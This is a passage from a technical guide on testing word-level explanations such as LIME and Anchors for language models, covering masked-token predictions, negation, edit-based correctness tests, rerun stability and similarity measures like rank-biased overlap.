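The first rule makes anchors brittle because the vocabulary contains many near-synonyms. Suppose a model fills "They live in a ___ house near the sea" with "big" at a probability of 0.22, just ahead of "large" at 0.20. If masking any one of three minor words lowers the probability of "big" by 0.03 and leaves the other candidates unchanged, "large" becomes the top token. The anchor must then contain all three words, even though the predicted meaning stays the same. A two-label sentiment classifier can't fail this way because its labels aren't synonyms.

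The user can group tokens that count as the same answer, such as "big" and "large". For Anchors, the user then checks whether the top token is still in the group. For LIME, the target score is the sum of the group's probabilities. The user should choose the list before running the search and publish it with the result, because a group chosen to suit the result can make almost any anchor look short.

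Another remedy is to accept the original token as long as it stays among the k most probable. This needs no list of synonyms, but a large k makes the test too easy. If "France" were among the ten most probable tokens even without "Paris" and "capital", the anchor would be empty. Researchers who test masked models face the same choice. According to *Life after BERT* (2022), Ettinger scored BERT both on a fixed set of answers and on the top k tokens of the whole vocabulary.

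The gap in probability between the top two tokens is worth checking before starting the search. Sharma and colleagues' system treats a small gap as a sign that the model is uncertain, and then uses linguistic features to choose between the two tokens. A small gap also means that an anchor for the top token alone will probably be long.

### Measuring one word's effect on another

Masked models allow a simple comparison that needs no surrogate. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, measure how much one word in a sentence affects the model's prediction of another:

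1. Mask the target word and record the model's output at that position.
2. Mask the context word as well, and record the output at the target position again.
3. Calculate the difference between the two outputs.

The third step has two versions. The first takes the probability of the original target word before the second masking and subtracts its probability afterward. This is one-word removal with the mask token as the replacement, and it works on a black-box model. If masking had produced the "Paris" probabilities, "Paris" would get 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 and "capital" would get 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. The second version measures the distance between the model's internal vectors at the target position before and after the second masking, so it requires access to the model and its scores have no sign.

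Repeating the steps for every pair of words gives a table of all the effects in a sentence. Masking two words in either order produces the same text, so a sentence of 20 single-token words needs only 210 queries. If the tokenizer splits a word, Wu and colleagues mask all its pieces together, which also makes sense for LIME.

One test of whether these effects follow grammar builds a tree from each table, linking every word to the word it depends on, and compares it with linguists' trees. On short newspaper sentences, the vector version got 58.6% of the links right and the probability version 52.7%. A BERT model with random weights got 16.9%, but linking each word to its neighbour got 49.5%. The effects clearly contain information about grammar, most of it about nearby words. Because the test compares the model with linguists' trees, it doesn't show which version more faithfully explains a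 particular blank.

Kajikawa, Isono and Wilcox (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Storage Cost in Sentence Comprehension*, use a similar comparison to estimate how much a reader has to keep in mind in the middle of a sentence. They mask all the words still to come and measure how BERT's predictions for them change when they also mask one of the earlier words. For a single blank, their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

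Σ p(v) × log₂(p(v)/q(v)),

where the sum runs over all tokens v, p is the prediction with the context word visible and q the prediction with it masked. If we treat every token except "France" as one, the divergence in the "Paris" example is about 3.8 bits for "Paris" and 0.5 for "capital". Distinguishing the other tokens could only raise these figures.

The divergence covers the whole prediction, so the user doesn't have to name a token. But because it can't be negative, it shows how strongly a word changes the prediction but not in which direction. When several words are missing, Kajikawa and colleagues add up the divergences at the blanks. This assumes that the blanks are independent, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption.

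Neither measure detects redundant evidence, and deleting one sentence at a time has the same limitation. If a sentence mentions both "Paris" and "the Eiffel Tower", masking either one may barely affect the model's prediction of "France".

### Training a model to accept masked text

All of these methods become less reliable when the model handles extra mask tokens poorly. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) address this in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* by changing the training. When fine-tuning RoBERTa as a classifier, they leave half of each training batch intact and mask a random share of the tokens, from 0% to 100%, in each text of the other half.

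Tests of this training method covered 16 classification datasets, with five models trained for each. Accuracy on intact text didn't fall. On completely masked text, ordinary classifiers did worse than a rule that always picks the most common label, while classifiers trained with the new method matched that rule. In a statistical test of the models' internal values, masked texts were consistently in-distribution only after the new training, apart from a few datasets at 100% masking. The new training takes about twice as many passes through the data.

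With such a model, masking the words that an explanation ranks highest is a fairer test of the explanation. Madsen and colleagues masked these words in steps, recalculated the ranking after each step, and compared the drop in performance with the drop from masking random words. The table shows some results for RoBERTa-base. A higher score means a more faithful explanation, and a negative score means the explanation did worse than random.

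| Explanation | Film reviews (SST-2) | Synthetic stories (bAbI-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the most damaging order of masking | 56.4 | 41.1 |
| Masking one token at a time, with sign | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Integrated Gradients, with sign | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Gradient | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient times input, with sign | −3.7 | 19.7 |

Masking-based explanations did much better on film reviews, but Integrated Gradients matched them on the synthetic stories. The test somewhat favours masking-based explanations because it also masks words, which is the same kind of bias that Pham and colleagues found. The method in the first row also directly optimises the test's result.

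LIME was not among the nine explanation methods, and the models were classifiers, not models that predict masked tokens. Further training a masked language model to fill blanks in texts with the same varying share of masked tokens would make its training data more like LIME's perturbed texts. But the explanation would then describe the retrained model rather than one already in use.

### What weight "not" should get

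Two studies from 2019 found that "not" often has no strong effect on how BERT fills a blank, even though it reverses the meaning of the sentence. Ettinger used pairs such as "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___", and checked whether BERT gave the true completion a higher probability than the false one. She concluded that BERT had no general understanding of negation. Her test had only 72 simple sentences and 16 more natural ones.

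In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) built a much larger test of 42,867 negated sentences. The table shows examples from BERT-large. Its last column is the log-probability with the negation minus the log-probability without it, which is the weight that one-word removal would give to "not".

| Sentence | Token | Without "not" | With "not" | Weight of "not" |
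|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds can / cannot ___ | fly | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| A beagle is / is not a type of ___ | dog | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Platonism is / is not named after ___ | Plato | −1.5 | −0.24 | +1.3 |
| Lexus is / is not owned by ___ | Toyota | −1.4 | −3.7 or lower | −2.3 or lower |

A faithful explanation of "fly" in "Birds cannot ___" should therefore give the negation a weight near zero, perhaps slightly positive. A large negative weight would misrepresent the model, even though it would look more sensible. In the Lexus sentence, "not" should get a clearly negative weight, because BERT replaced "Toyota" with "Ferrari", "Fiat" and "BMW". LIME's weights may differ somewhat from these one-word figures.

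Because "cannot" is a single word, deleting it removes "can" as well as the negation, leaving "Birds ___". To measure the effect of the negation alone, the user has to replace "cannot" with "can".

Adding "not" often changed BERT's first choice. Depending on the group of facts, BERT-large kept the same top token in 0.3% to 54.2% of the pairs. The ranking of the whole vocabulary hardly changed, though, and in most groups of facts, swapping the subject for one with a different answer changed it more than adding "not" did. An anchor for the top token may therefore include "not" even where LIME gives it a modest weight.

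The same study provides a check for a new LIME setup. Adding the misleading word "Talk?" before "Birds can ___" raised the log-probability of "talk" from −2.8 to −0.2 and lowered that of "fly" from −0.5 to −2.5. For this model, one-word removal should therefore give "Talk" a weight of about +2.6 if the target is "talk" and about −2.0 if it is "fly". If LIME's weights have the wrong signs, the setup probably has an error, such as reading the wrong blank.

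Results for masked-token predictions don't carry over to classifiers built on the same model. Kassner and Schütze found that BERT filled blanks poorly in new negated sentences from an artificial dataset, but after training on labelled examples it classified such sentences as true or false with 100% accuracy. An accurate explanation can therefore give "not" a weight near zero for a blank and a large weight for a sentiment label.

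*Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) cites evidence from 2023 to 2025 that negation still makes language understanding harder for both BERT-like models and large language models. One remedy it describes, from Rezaei and Blanco's *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025), is to train BERT-like models further on predicting whether the next sentence will be affirmative or negated. Such training can change how a model treats "not", so the figures for BERT-large are no guide to another model. Querying the model with and without the negation before running LIME shows what weight to expect for it.

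## Testing explanations with small edits

Small edits can help detect whether an explanation is wrong about the model or unstable, but each problem needs its own test. We test correctness by using the explanation to predict how an edit will change the model's output, then running the model on the edited text. We test stability by rerunning the explanation method on the same text, or on a reworded text with the same meaning and predicted label, and comparing the explanations.

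A method can pass one test and fail the other. For example, one that always ranked words alphabetically would give the same explanation on every run, but its rankings wouldn't help predict the model's behavior.

### Predicting what an edit does

The kernel-weighted surrogate for "This movie is not bad" gave "not" a weight of 0.60 and "bad" a weight of 0.30. The anchor consisted of the same two words. The table compares the predictions of the surrogate and the anchor with the output of the imaginary classifier, which responds only to "not" and "bad". The surrogate has no weight for new words such as "terrible", so we assume that they add nothing to its prediction.

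| Edited text | Surrogate predicts | Classifier returns | Anchor predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| This movie is not bad (no edit) | 0.83 | 0.9 | positive |
| This is not bad | 0.83 | 0.9 | positive |
| This movie is not | 0.53 | 0.4 | no claim |
| This movie is bad | 0.23 | 0.1 | no claim |
| This movie is | −0.07 | 0.6 | no claim |
| This movie is not terrible | 0.53 | 0.4 | no claim |
| It's false that this movie is not bad | 0.83 | 0.9 | positive |

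When "bad" is deleted, the surrogate predicts 0.53 (positive), but the classifier returns 0.4 (negative). Ribeiro and colleagues intend an anchor to apply only when all its words are present, so this one makes no prediction. It avoids the surrogate's mistake, but it can't show the user that deleting "bad" changes the label.

In the last row, both explanations correctly predict the classifier's output, even though the classifier misclassifies the sentence, because the test compares an explanation with the model's output rather than the correct label.

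#### A procedure

The user should write down each prediction before querying the model, since it is easy to find a reason for any result afterwards. A basic test has five steps:

1. Delete the words with the largest weights, first one at a time and then together. The score should change by about the sum of their weights.
2. Delete several low-weight words together. The score should barely change, and an anchor that doesn't contain these words should still hold.
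3. Replace an important word with a synonym. If the score changes as much as it does after deletion, the model depends on that particular word and not on its meaning.
4. Insert a negation before an important word. LIME has no weight for a word that wasn't in the text, so this step tests whether a reader can apply the explanation to other sentences.
5. Compare the prediction errors with those of a simple guess, such as "the score won't change".

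Deleting low-weight words together can reveal redundant evidence, which single deletions miss.

Only edits that keep an anchor's words can test its precision. One changed label doesn't refute a precision of 0.95, so the user should try many such edits and count how often the label changes. If inserting words often changes the label, the precision doesn't extend to longer texts, which the search never sampled.

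The steps also work for question answering and masked language models, with two adjustments. In question answering, the user needs to judge whether an answer has changed by the same rule as in the original explanation. In a fill-in-the-blank prompt, the expected effect of a negation may be close to zero, as it was for BERT's "Birds cannot ___".

Deleting the whole question is another useful test for question answering models. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) did this in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* with a BERT model that chooses among several answers to a question about a passage. The model was right 65.7% of the time. With an empty question, it chose the same answer as before in 64.0% of cases, usually with almost the same confidence. An explanation that gives the question's words little weight may therefore seem odd but be correct for such a model.

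#### The choice of edit affects the result

Pham and colleagues found that tests that delete words favour explanations based on deletion. Ju and colleagues show that a researcher can make any of three methods score best by choosing how to edit the words. They changed the 20% of words ranked highest in film reviews and measured the average fall in the probability of the predicted label, counting a larger fall as better.

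| Explanation method | Test deletes the words | Test replaces them with BERT's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| One-word deletion | 0.541 | 0.378 |
| Input marginalisation | 0.477 | 0.391 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 |

HEDGE scores phrases by replacing all the other words with padding tokens. It ranked last in both tests, but first when Ju and colleagues padded the unimportant words instead.

They conclude that researchers should not use such tests to rank explanation methods. That is reasonable if the aim is to find the most faithful method in general. But a user who wants to know how deleting a word affects the model's output can still test that, as long as they report the type of edit with the result. Testing with a second type of edit shows whether the explanation is useful beyond the edits that produced it.

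### A test on rewritten texts

In *LAMP*, Chen, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested how well explanations predict a language model's response to rewritten text. Their own method, LAMP, prompts the model for the reasons behind its label and a weight for each. It then makes small changes to the weights, prompts the model for a new probability after each change, and fits a linear surrogate to these probabilities.

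The test had three steps:

1. A language model rewrote the text, putting more emphasis on some reasons or words and less on others.
2. The tested model stated a probability for the rewritten text.
3. The surrogate predicted this probability, and the researchers calculated the Brier score.

The Brier score here is the squared difference between the two probabilities, averaged over the texts:

(model's probability − predicted probability)²

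A perfect prediction scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Always predicting 0.5 can't score worse than 0.25, so it is a useful baseline. The table shows the results for film reviews.

| Model | LIME | Anchors | SHAP | LAMP | Always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.361 | 0.058 | 0.026 | 0.030 | 0.173 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.721 | 0.323 | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.228 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.572 | 0.187 | 0.019 | 0.043 | 0.116 |
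| Mistral Large | 0.617 | 0.178 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.167 |

LIME did worse than the constant guess on all four models, and Anchors did worse on three. The other two datasets contained prompts that only seem harmful and hateful posts. Across all three datasets, LIME beat the constant guess in 3 of 11 comparisons, Anchors in 4 and SHAP in 10. (There is no twelfth comparison because the paper gives the constant guess a score of 0.365 there, which is impossible. It may be a copying error, since another baseline has the same value.)

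These scores say little about LIME with its usual settings:

- The LIME version used 50 perturbed texts instead of 5,000, with no locality kernel. A film review can easily have more than 50 distinct words, and 50 texts can't determine that many weights.
- An anchor predicts a label or nothing. Chen and colleagues turned it into a number by interpolating between the original probability and 0.5, so Anchors had to make predictions even where it normally wouldn't.
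- The rewriting instructions for LIME and SHAP came from word weights and those for LAMP from its reasons, so the methods predicted responses to different texts.
- LAMP also asked the model how much each reason mattered in the rewritten text. Its predictions therefore used information from after the edit, whereas a reader normally has only the original explanation.

The comparison also lacks the most obvious baseline, predicting that the probability won't change. The rewritten texts stayed close to the originals in meaning, so this guess might have done well. Without this baseline, we can't tell how much of the success of LAMP and SHAP came from identifying which words or reasons mattered.

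Despite these problems, one result shows why reporting R² doesn't replace an edit test. For film reviews and GPT-4.1-mini, the LIME and LAMP surrogates had almost the same R² on the perturbed texts used to fit them (0.41 and 0.42), but very different Brier scores on rewritten texts (0.361 and 0.030).

The score of the "not bad" surrogate also depends heavily on which edits are tested. On the two edited texts, one without "bad" and one without "not", its average squared error is 0.02, compared with 0.09 for always predicting 0.5. Adding the text with both words removed raises the surrogate's error to 0.16 and lowers the constant guess's error to 0.06.

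### Edits that should change nothing

Some edits leave the meaning intact, so the label should stay the same. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, looked for such edits that change the model's prediction. They generated paraphrases by translating sentences into other languages and back, and kept those that changed the output. They then turned individual edits into replacement rules, such as replacing "movie" with "film", and had people reject rules that changed the meaning.

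The flip rate in the table is the share of correct predictions that became wrong when the rule was applied.

| Task | Rule | Flip rate | Example of a changed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about passages | "What is" → "What's" | 2% | "What's the NASUWT?": "Trade unions" became "Teachers in Wales" |
| Questions about passages | "?" → "??" | 3% | "How long is the Rhine??": "1,230 km" became "more than 1,050,000" |
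| Questions about pictures | "What" → "Which" before a noun | 3.9% | "Which color is the jet?": "Gray" became "White" |
| Questions about pictures | "color" → "colour" | 2.2% | "What colour is the tray?": "Pink" became "Green" |
| Sentiment | "is" → "was" | 4% | "Ray Charles was legendary": positive became negative |
| Sentiment | "movie" → "film" | 2% | "Yeah, the film pretty much sucked": negative became positive |

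Each rule affects few predictions, but together the four rules for questions about pictures (the table shows two) changed more than 10% of predictions. For sentiment, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 16 accepted rules and applied them to reviews that the model had labelled correctly. The model got 12.6% of the resulting texts wrong. After they added edited examples to the training data and retrained the model, this fell to 3.4%, with no significant change in ordinary accuracy. Explanations made before retraining describe the old model, so the user has to generate them again.

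The sentiment model was simple and used single words and pairs of neighbouring words. These flip rates don't apply to current language models, but users can easily try the same rules on any model.

LIME and Anchors can easily miss this kind of weakness. For "Ray Charles is legendary", LIME with deletion measures the effect of removing "is", not of replacing it with "was". The weight of "is" could therefore be near zero even though changing its tense reverses the label. Anchors is more likely to detect the problem if it replaces words with similar ones, because "was" may be among them. If it replaces words with "UNK", it doesn't test "was" either.

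When an edit of this kind changes the label, the user has found a fault in the model. The stability test covers cases where the label stays the same but the explanation changes.

### How much an explanation changes between runs

An unstable explanation can have several causes. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME's variants, list changes in the input, the perturbation method, random sampling, repeated runs and the model itself. They point out that the person receiving the explanation doesn't know which of these is responsible. The easiest one to isolate is random sampling, because rerunning LIME on the same text with the same settings changes nothing else. (A chat model that answers partly at random adds variation of its own.)

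A fixed random seed makes LIME return the same weights every time, but it only hides the variation. The user should run LIME with several seeds and compare the results. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) does this for images of documents and defines consistency as the average correlation between runs:

consistency = 2/(R(R − 1)) × Σ ρ(run a, run b)

R is the number of runs, the sum covers every pair of runs (ten pairs for five runs), and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. The formula also works for words. A long text has many words with weights near zero, and the order of these words is mostly random, so it is better to report the correlation for the top words separately.

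*Are Your Explanations Reliable?* tested how much LIME's explanations depend on the number of perturbed texts. It compared explanations generated from 1,000 to 7,000 perturbed texts with one generated from the default of 5,000. The models were classifiers based on BERT and two of its variants.

| Type of text | Average length | Mean similarity to the default | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-bias texts | 11 words | 82.0% | 75.5% |
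| Descriptions of symptoms | 29 words | 84.0% | 72.9% |
| Film reviews | 230 words | 71.5% | 67.3% |

The explanations for film reviews varied most. With fewer than about 4,000 perturbed texts, a slight change in the number clearly changed the explanation. Explanations for short texts were fairly stable with far fewer. The study tested at most 7,000 perturbed texts, so it doesn't show whether a much larger sample would make explanations of long reviews stable.

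Rerunning Anchors can return different sets of words that are all sufficient, so the useful figure is how often each word appears, for example in 9 of 10 runs.

### Measuring how similar two explanations are

The result of a stability test also depends on how we compare explanations. Four measures are common:

- The Jaccard index is the word overlap that Lopardo and colleagues used for anchors. It ignores the ranking.
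- Spearman's correlation is based on how far each word moves between the two rankings.
- Kendall's tau is based on how many pairs of words change their order.
- Rank-biased overlap (RBO) compares the top word, then the top two, then the top three and so on, and gives the first comparisons the most weight.

For two lists A and B, RBO is

(1 − p) × Σ p^(d−1) × (number of words that the top d of A and B share)/d,

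where the sum runs over the depths d = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The setting p lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller p puts more weight on the top of the list. The table compares the ranking "superb", "slow", "old" with two altered versions. It uses p = 0.5 and divides RBO by its value for identical lists, so that a perfect match scores 1.

| Altered ranking | Jaccard | Spearman | Kendall | RBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
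| "slow", "superb", "old" | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| "superb", "old", "slow" | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.86 |

Only RBO gives more weight to a change in the top word than to a change further down the list. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* uses it partly for this reason and partly because it can compare lists with different words and lengths.

In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice matters. They searched for word swaps that kept the label but made the LIME explanations before and after the swap less similar than a set threshold. With a threshold of 50% and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the search succeeded for the following shares of texts.

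| Measure | Gender-bias texts | Descriptions of symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall | 100% | 100% |
| Jaccard | 88% | 98% |
| Spearman | 83% | 92% |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 40% | 24% |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 7% | 8% |

With the same model and method, one researcher could report that LIME always fails and another that it almost never does. Burger and colleagues consider Kendall useless here because ordinary variation between runs is enough to push it below the threshold. Their formula also differs from the usual one, as it counts the positions where the two lists have different words, so moving one word to the top can make every position count as different.

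In one of Burger and colleagues' examples, a description of stomach trouble, the search replaced "lot" with "lots" and "vomit" with "puked". "Vomit" had ranked third in the explanation with a weight of 0.35, and "puked" now ranked third with 0.34. All four measures count this as one word disappearing and another appearing, although the model treated the two almost identically. The paper therefore proposes giving partial credit for synonyms. A user comparing explanations by hand can match each replaced word with its replacement.

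### Rewording that changes the explanation

*Are Your Explanations Reliable?* also presents XAIFooler, an algorithm that searches for word swaps that change the explanation as much as possible. It doesn't replace the top words, because that would change the explanation trivially. It tries replacements for the other words and keeps those that lower the RBO, as long as the predicted label stays the same and the replacement has a similar meaning and the same part of speech.

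In one example, a patient describes a rash that "gets" worse in winter and says they have to moisturise "regularly". XAIFooler changed these words to "becomes" and "consistently". The predicted disease stayed the same, but "joint", from "joint pain", fell from third to eleventh in the explanation's ranking of important words.

The table shows how many of the top words for BERT classifiers stayed at the top after an edit. The reruns column is the baseline, with no edit.

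| Type of text | Rerun only | Random swaps | XAIFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, top 5 | 83% | 80% | 72% |
| Descriptions of symptoms, top 3 | 85% | 80% | 74% |
| Gender-bias texts, top 2 | 87% | 75% | 71% |

XAIFooler removed 28% of the top five words from film-review explanations, compared with a baseline of 17% from rerunning LIME alone. For the gender-bias texts, random swaps caused most of the change in the explanations, so ordinary rewording can change an explanation even if nobody is trying to manipulate it. The swaps preserved the meaning less well, though, which may account for part of their effect.

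The order of the top words changed more than the set of words did. For symptom descriptions, the average rank correlation was 0.76 between reruns and 0.46 after the attack, with negative values counted as zero.

Earlier studies probably exaggerated the problem. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* criticises one of them for using small samples and for allowing swaps of the most important words. But its own edited film reviews scored about half as natural as the originals on a standard measure of how predictable a text is to a language model, and some swaps may have changed the meaning slightly.

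At least one XAIFooler example also has a simpler cause. In a post labelled as hate speech, XAIFooler replaced "think" with "thinking", which already occurred in the text, and "thinking" rose from fifth place to first. The study used ELI5's version of LIME, which by default removes all occurrences of a word together, so the weight for "thinking" now covered an extra occurrence. The explanation changed because the swap had changed the list of words. Avoiding swaps that introduce a word already in the text prevents this.

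A failed search doesn't prove that an explanation is stable, because a better search might succeed. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) examines other ways to choose the swaps. But thorough searches are slow, and Burger and colleagues left out film reviews because generating the examples would have taken about 125 days on one graphics processor. For a single explanation, ten careful paraphrases and a few reruns are a more realistic check.

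### When the model's reasons have changed

An explanation that changes after a small edit may still be correct. Ju and colleagues argue that rewording a text may change how the model reaches its prediction even if the label stays the same, in which case a faithful explanation should change too. An unchanged label is weak evidence that the reasoning stayed the same, because with two labels, even completely random reasoning would give the same label half the time.

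The objection is sound, and *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* leaves the source of the instability to future work. But a user can investigate a single explanation with a few more queries. For example, if "joint" drops from third place to eleventh after a rewording, the user can delete it from both versions and compare the effects. The probabilities below are invented.

| Text | With "joint" | Without "joint" | Difference |
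|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Reworded, if the model has changed its reasons | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Reworded, if it has not | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.20 |

In the second row, the model relies less on "joint" after the rewording, so the new explanation correctly ranks it lower. In the third row, the word matters as much as before, so the lower rank is probably an error in the explanation.

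One deletion isn't conclusive, because LIME fits its weights to many incomplete texts as well as the full one. A stricter check uses the same presence vectors for both versions, so that LIME removes words from the same positions in both. If the weights still differ, the difference comes from the model's outputs rather than the random choice of texts. If changing the replacement for removed words makes the difference disappear, it probably comes from how the model handles damaged text.

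The user can measure the original anchor's precision on perturbed versions of the reworded text. If the precision is still above 0.95, the original anchor remains valid, even if a new search returns different words.

A change in the explanation matters to the reader even when it correctly reflects the model. If the model relies on different words when "gets worse" is replaced with "becomes worse", an explanation of one sentence can't be used for the other. This gives a content moderator or a doctor reason to distrust the model as well as the explanation.

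### What to report with an explanation

- The exact text, the model and its version, and the target score, including the label, answer or token it refers to.
- The units removed, what replaced them, and the number of perturbed texts.
- For LIME, the kernel width and R². For Anchors, the required precision, the precision of the empty rule, and how coverage was calculated.
- The number of reruns, how well they agreed, and the similarity measure used, with its settings.
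- The edits tried, with the predicted and observed change for each, and the error of a simple guess such as "no change".
- The number of paraphrases tried, how many changed the label, and how much the explanation changed in the others compared with plain reruns.
- Any edit that contradicted the explanation, with the full edited text and the model's output.
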